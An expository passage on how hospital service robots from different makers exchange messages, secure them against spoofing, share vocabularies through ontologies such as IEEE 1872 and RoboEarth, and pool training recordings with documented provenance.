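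Comparisons between makers need more care. Suppose one maker's robots report 12 protective-field violations in 400 km and another's report 5 in 100 km. Those are rates of 3 and 5 per 100 km, but the second maker's robots may monitor a wider area. The factsheet can include the outline of the safety fields at different speeds, which would help show whether they do. Error counts are harder to compare where makers define their own error types, because a maker that reports every small problem will look worse than one that reports few.

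The main drawback of a common format is that manufacturers may provide only what it requires. A robot that sent the message from the junction would conform to the format without giving a reason for anything it did. If the hospital asks only for "VDA 5050 compatible" robots, a manufacturer has little incentive to provide more, and might even leave out data that its own interface used to supply. The format leaves room for additional information, so the hospital can require it in the contract, and should also require the manufacturer to document what each added field means.

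VDA's rule against basing decisions on the information field is sensible, though it limits what other machines can do with reasons added there. If fleet managers closed corridors because of free text, a change of wording in one maker's update could stop another maker's robots. Makers can already use the information field to give reasons to people, but reasons that machines will act on need a defined field.

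### False messages

A published format also makes it easier for an intruder to write a convincing message. VDA excludes cybersecurity from its specification and leaves protection to whoever configures the broker. On a badly configured broker, anyone on the hospital's network could send the delivery robot a new order or cancel its current one. An intruder could also pose as a robot and report a position in corridor B, causing the fleet manager to keep other robots away. The false position would also enter the hospital's record of events.

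Keeping the format secret would be a poor defence, because an intruder on the network could record messages and work out the format. The broker should first require a digital certificate from every robot and fleet manager, and encrypt the connections. It should also restrict what each can send. VDA's suggested topic names include the manufacturer and serial number, so the broker can limit each robot to its own topics and let only the fleet manager send orders.

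Someone who takes over the broker could still alter messages. To make changes detectable, the sender can add a digital signature that covers the whole message, including its timestamp and sequence number. The recipient can then also recognize and reject an old message that has been resent. The standard message header has no field for a signature, so the makers would have to agree on one.

Neither measure helps if a genuine robot sends false data. It may have a virus or, probably far more often, a detector that is wrong. If the hospital adds obstacle reports to its messages, one mistaken report of a bed could send five robots, instead of just one, on a 25 m detour, for a total of 125 m of unnecessary driving. Giving each report an expiry time limits the damage, as does asking the next robot that passes to check. The fleet manager can also reject impossible reports, such as one showing that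 a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s moved 50 m in ten seconds.

A fleet's manager could also gain from exaggeration, because Open-RMF's judge compares the itineraries that the fleets submit. If the linen robot could back out of corridor B in 15 seconds but its fleet manager submits an itinerary that takes 40, the delivery robot has to wait 25 seconds unnecessarily. The hospital can catch this by comparing submitted itineraries with how long the same manoeuvres take in practice, if it stores both.

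The most important protection is to keep safety functions independent of messages from other machines. A report that a corridor is clear may influence the delivery robot's route, but must never stop it from braking when its own sensors detect a person. Outside messages should be able to slow the robot or make it more cautious, for example when a corridor camera reports a visitor around the corner. An intruder could still delay deliveries by sending false warnings, so the hospital needs staff who can carry urgent medication by hand.

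## Shared vocabularies and shared data for robots

Suppose two robots both send the fleet manager the message "obstacle in corridor A". The linen robot sends it only when it detects a person. A floor cleaner from another maker sends it for anything more than 5 cm high, such as a dropped box of gloves. Both messages are in the correct format, but a fleet manager that treats them alike will either make robots slow down unnecessarily for a box or let them approach a person too fast.

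An ontology prevents confusion between robots that use the same word differently by defining each maker's word in shared terms. For example, a linen robot's "obstacle" may mean a person, while a cleaning robot's means any object above 5 cm. If every person counts as such an object, software can infer that any obstacle for the linen robot is also an obstacle for the cleaning robot. It can't translate in the other direction, because the cleaning robot's obstacle may be a box.

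### From a bed to a closed corridor

An ontology consists of classes (kinds of things), relations (links between things) and axioms (statements that always hold). A program called a reasoner derives what follows from the axioms. These four axioms would let robots share information about corridor A. In them, *x* is a thing, *c* a corridor, *r* a robot, *g* the width of a gap and *w* the width a robot needs.

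| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bed(*x*) → Barrier(*x*) | Every bed is a barrier |
| 2 | Person(*x*) → ¬Barrier(*x*) | No person is a barrier |
| 3 | Barrier(*x*) ∧ standsIn(*x*, *c*) ∧ leavesGap(*x*, *g*) ∧ needs(*r*, *w*) ∧ *w* > *g* → closedTo(*c*, *r*) | A corridor is closed to a robot that is too wide for the gap beside a barrier |
| 4 | narrowestGap(*c*, *g*) ∧ needs(*r*, *w*) ∧ *w* ≤ *g* → openTo(*c*, *r*) | A corridor is open to a robot that fits through its narrowest gap |

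The delivery robot reports that bed 17 stands in corridor A and leaves a gap of 0.7 m, but the linen robot needs 1.1 m. The bed is a barrier by axiom 1, and the corridor is closed to the linen robot by axiom 3, although nobody programmed that robot to react to beds.

A slim robot that carries lab samples needs only 0.6 m, so axiom 3 doesn't close the corridor to it. But the reasoner can't yet conclude that the corridor is open, because ontologies usually treat an unstated fact as unknown, not false, and there may be another bed further along. Once a robot has scanned the whole corridor and reported 0.7 m as the narrowest gap, the reasoner can use axiom 4 to conclude that the corridor is open to the slim robot.

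The steps of the derivation also serve as an explanation. An engineer who asks why the linen robot stayed out of corridor A can read that it needs 1.1 m of space, that bed 17 left only 0.7 m, and which robot reported the bed.

None of this includes the detector's confidence of 0.62. The database either contains "Bed 17 is a bed" or it doesn't, so if the delivery robot mistook a shadow for a bed, the linen robot will make the same detour even though its reasoning is valid. A better ontology stores each sighting as a separate entity. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) describes how RoboEarth, a European project of the early 2010s, recorded the sighting of a bottle by linking it to a position, a time and the recognition model that had found it. If the record also included the detector's confidence, each robot could apply its own threshold before accepting the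 bed as real, and an investigator could trace a mistaken detour to one sighting by one detector.

### The IEEE vocabularies

Standards bodies have tried to define such terms so that each maker doesn't have to invent its own. IEEE 1872-2015 contains a core ontology called CORA. According to *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (2022), CORA defines three concepts: robot, robot group and robot system. It extends SUMO, a general-purpose ontology with broad classes such as "object". Other parts of the standard cover robot components, positions and physical environments.

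The standard has no terms for a corridor with a bed in it, so users have to extend it. *An ontology-based approach to data exchanges for robot navigation on construction sites* (2021) links CORA to architects' digital plans, which already contain walls, doors and rooms. A hospital could take descriptions of its corridors from the same kind of plan. *Can I do it* (2024) describes an extension with the concepts of task, capability, action and behaviour. A robot may have several behaviours for one action. For the action "get past the bed", it could steer around the bed or wait for a porter.

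*A generic ontology and recovery protocols for Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) systems* (2020) argues that the core standard, the 2015 ontology, includes humans only as operators who plan and carry out a task with a semi-autonomous robot. It is of little use for physical contact between a robot and a visitor who is just walking past.

IEEE 1872.2-2021 extends the core ontology to autonomous robots with general concepts and axioms, reusable design patterns and worked cases. *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* considers it highly relevant to describing what mixed groups of robots can do. IEEE 1872.1-2024 covers how to represent tasks. *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration* (2026), a paper on governing service robots, already cites it.

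IEEE 7007-2021 is an ontology for "ethically driven" robots, with separate parts for norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and handling ethical violations. The transparency part gives designers formal terms for explanations and responsibility. A log could use these terms to link the turn into corridor B to the explanation the nurse received and to the company answerable for the route planner. A manufacturer still has to record that link, and the explanation could still be false.

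The known users of these standards are mostly researchers, and commercial robots that exchange messages in their terms are hard to find. One reason may be that these standards establish terminology. Winfield and Studley divide technical standards into five types and observe that products typically conform to specifications, test methods and procedures. A hospital can ask for robots that accept VDA 5050 orders and test whether they do, but it would learn very little about what a robot will send from the claim that it "uses IEEE 1872".

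### Robots that reused other robots' instructions

RoboEarth tested whether a shared vocabulary could let robots use each other's knowledge. Its researchers imagined a Wikipedia for robots, from which a robot could download maps, models of objects and "action recipes". These recipes describe tasks in terms that don't depend on a particular robot's hardware.

Waibel and colleagues report three early experiments. In the first, football robots of two designs, with different wheels and software, took turns looking for the shortest route through a maze of 48 squares. Each robot downloaded a table of what earlier robots had learned, improved it and uploaded it, until they all took the shortest path. They could share the table because both designs had the same few skills, such as "move 1 m forward". In the second, a robot with no prior knowledge of the task or the room downloaded what it needed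 to serve a patient a drink in a mock hospital room. In the third, a robot arm with sensitive joints worked out how a cupboard door swings, and a less sensitive arm downloaded the result and opened the door.

Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments*, extended the drink task to two different robots in two rooms. Before using a recipe, each robot compared its requirements with a description of the robot's own parts and software. If the recipe required "a map of the environment" and the robot could read only flat laser maps, the reasoner could infer that a laser map is a kind of environment map and so met the requirement. Finding and checking the recipe took about 1.4 seconds for a robot whose description listed 158 components. The first robot had to work out how the cupboard door opened. The second reused the resulting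 model, which it needed because its arm was too stiff to work out the door's motion by touch.

These experiments showed that reuse was possible but not how often it worked. Tenorth and colleagues thought it was hardly possible to evaluate such a system quantitatively, and warned that matching requirements to capabilities can't guarantee success. New Atlas reported that robots of different models mapped two rooms from the same instructions at the final demonstration in January 2014. Cursor's *Cooperating researchers make robots learn from each other* reports that the drink ended up on the floor, but still counts the test a success.

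Someone investigating that spill could have read in the recipe that the robot was to grasp the bottle, drive to the bed, hold out the bottle, and open the gripper. But recipes at that stage described actions only in symbols, with no forces or accelerations. If the gripper had held the bottle too loosely, the reason would not have been in the shared description.

### An ontology that explains a choice of plan

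Robots can use the same formal terms to explain themselves to people. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents the ontology behind the group's 2026 system for explaining robots' plans. One plan counts as better than another only if it has a lower cost, a shorter expected duration and fewer tasks. Rules in a separate logic program make these comparisons, because the ontology language can't express that one number is better than another.

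In one example, someone asks a robot for a drink. Bringing tea takes six tasks and 27 seconds, and bringing cola takes eight tasks and 59 seconds. The plans' costs are also 27 and 59, so the robot infers that tea is the better plan. An algorithm then collects the differences between the plans and puts them into sentences.

The rule is strict, so it avoids overstating a plan's advantages but is sometimes unhelpful. For the robot that weighs expected distances, corridor B is better because its expected distance is 65 m, compared with 80.3 m for corridor A. If corridor B also had a door to open, its plan would contain an extra task, and neither plan would count as better under the rule. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues invite users to set their own criterion, for example by giving cost more weight. The robot has to pick its route using the same criterion the hospital chooses, or the explanation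 won't be faithful.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested the new method on 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions, against an older algorithm that describes each plan separately. At the most detailed setting, the new method needed about 70% fewer facts, but its explanations would still have taken over four minutes to hear, compared with 13 minutes for the older algorithm. At the shortest setting, they would have taken about nine seconds. The researchers calculated these times from word counts and did not test whether people understood the explanations.

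Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues shortened the text in the 2026 system by having a language model reword it. Across 153 comparisons, this cut the most detailed version from an average of 1,789 words to 132.

### Sharing recordings instead of concepts

A learned policy doesn't store its knowledge as concepts like "barrier", so makers can't pass that knowledge on in a recipe. Instead, they share the policy's weights or the recordings it learned from. *RoboBrain* (2014), an early attempt to cover both kinds of knowledge, describes one database that held facts from internet sources and representations learned by different research groups.

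The best-known collection of recordings is Open X-Embodiment, which 21 institutions published in October 2023. It pooled 60 existing datasets, with more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The collaborators converted everything to one format, RLDS, which stores each recording as a series of steps, each containing what the robot observed and what it did. To train a single model on many arms, they also reduced each action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens.

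The seven numbers meant different things on different robots. The collaborators left each dataset's coordinate frame unchanged and let the values represent positions or speeds, either absolute or relative. They acknowledged that the same seven numbers could therefore produce very different motions. This is the same problem as with "obstacle", but here the model had to learn the differences, presumably by recognising from the camera image which robot it was controlling.

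Pooling the data still improved performance. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model called RT-1-X succeeded about 50% more often on average than the methods those laboratories had been using. A much larger model, RT-2-X, was tested on skills that appeared in recordings from a different robot arm but not in those from its own robot. It succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 27.3% for a model trained without the pooled data. When the researchers left out the one dataset that contained those skills, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%.

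AgiBot World, released in 2025 by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and its partners, avoids the differences between robots by using data from about 100 robots of the same design. Like Open X-Embodiment, it has over a million recordings. Its developers report that policies trained on it did 30% better on average than policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. People who use the same hardware don't need to translate the data for their robots, but others still do.

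SmolVLA (2025) trained a robot model on hundreds of small datasets that hobbyists and researchers had uploaded in a common format. A camera labelled "laptop" could be above the robot, beside it or on its wrist, depending on who had made the recording. Some task descriptions were as bare as "Hold" or "Up". The SmolVLA team had to standardise the camera names by hand and have a vision-language model write new task descriptions.

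Four types of robot made up over 85% of the recordings in Open X-Embodiment, so OXE-AugE (December 2025) edited other arms into the images and more than tripled the collection. This may well make policies more robust, but much of the new data shows robots doing things they never did.

### Tracing a decision to a recording

If the hospital robot had learned to turn away from porters instead of beds, engineers might find the cause in the training data in an afternoon, provided the recordings were documented well enough to search. If they found that 1,900 of the 2,000 recordings with a bed in the corridor also had a porter next to it, they would have a likely cause.

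*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about how people collected it and what it contains. To trace a robot's decision, engineers also need details of individual recordings and of the training run.

| What to document | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Robot model, camera positions, units and coordinate frames | Whether the same numbers mean the same movement on another robot |
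| Who or what was driving | Whether a person chose the turn or an earlier policy did |
| Place, date and permission to share | Whether patients appear, and whether the manufacturer may still use the images |
| Objects and people in view, in defined terms | How often beds appeared without porters |
| The original instruction and any rewording | Whether "avoid the bed" came from the driver or from a language model |
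| Edits, and recordings left out | Whether the robot in the picture was really there, and whether failures are missing |
| Datasets used in training, in what proportions, and a hash of the resulting weights | Which recordings could have influenced the version in corridor B |

Shared vocabularies are useful here even for robots that don't reason with them. If one laboratory tags a trolley bed as "bed", another as "stretcher" and a third as "obstacle", the search will miss most of the recordings. PROV-O, an ontology for the history of data, was adopted by the web standards body W3C in 2013. It has classes for things, activities and the people or organisations responsible, and relations such as "was derived from". Software could use it to trace the weights in the robot's log to the training run, then to a version of the dataset, and then to a recording made in another hospital two years earlier.

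Such a chain shows which recordings could have influenced a decision. To learn which ones did, engineers have to retrain the policy without some of them and see whether its behaviour changes. The Open X-Embodiment researchers did this by leaving out one dataset, but they compared performance across a whole set of skills. Retraining a large model to explain a single turn would rarely be worth the expense, and removing one recording from a million would probably have no measurable effect.

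Model weights shared without their training history can't be traced. If the delivery robot's manufacturer started from someone else's openly available model, it may not know what data that model was trained on. The hospital should ask for documentation of both the original model and the manufacturer's changes to it, and should expect some of it not to exist.

### Are ontologies worth the trouble?

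One objection to ontologies is the labour of writing them. Bozcuoğlu and Liu, who work at Huawei, revisited RoboEarth in *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) and concluded that people could write general household knowledge once, but that writing out every action by hand soon becomes impractical. Adoption has also been slow. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, found little evidence of tools to support robot ontologies. Developers also have not agreed on which general ontology to build on, so two systems that each have an ontology could still need a translator. CORA extends SUMO, RoboEarth's vocabulary descends from OpenCyc, and Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues use DUL.

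A language model can interpret "bed across corridor A, 0.7 m free" without formal axioms, and will probably infer that a robot 1.1 m wide should take another route. It also handles other wordings, such as "stretcher" or "trolley", and spelling mistakes.

The best reply is that people can check definitions before any robot relies on them. Suppose an engineer adds an axiom that no corridor is both open and closed to the same robot, and has a solver look for a contradiction. The solver will find one in the case where a robot measured the narrowest gap as 1.5 m before the bed arrived. Axiom 4 then implies that corridor A is open to the linen robot, and axiom 3 implies that it is closed. Without sending a robot anywhere, the engineer has learned that the measurements need expiry times. If she used a language model instead, she could usefully measure its error rate over thousands of cases, but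 she couldn't rule out a contradiction in the next one.

Bozcuoğlu and Liu trained a small language model on 350 recipes, some from RoboEarth and some written by GPT-4 and reviewed, so that it could produce new recipes in RoboEarth's vocabulary. When asked to serve a drink, the model made a sensible choice and picked a mug from a simulated room. But the recipe printed in the paper classes the mug as a drinking bottle and a table as a bed. Bozcuoğlu and Liu do not comment on these labels, which may come from the original recipe, in which a robot brought a bottle to a patient in bed. A reasoner would catch both mistakes if the database already listed the objects as a mug and a table and somebody had written the axioms "no mug is a bottle" and "no table is a bed". Without those axioms, the reasoner would accept that the same object is both a table and a bed.

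A reasoner checks whether statements are consistent, so it can miss a false report of a bed if that report is consistent with everything else in the database. Turning the rules people care about into axioms is also difficult. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judged that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could use to certify a system's behaviour.

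The objection therefore holds for encyclopedias of everything a robot might meet, but not for short vocabularies covering the few terms that several machines act on. The hospital needs agreed definitions of perhaps twenty terms, including "person", "barrier", "closed" and "contact", and could write them into its purchase contracts. Language models can draft the axioms, translate each maker's words into them and phrase the results for the nurse. Where a wrong label could send a robot towards a person, a reasoner should check the model's translation before the fleet manager acts on it.
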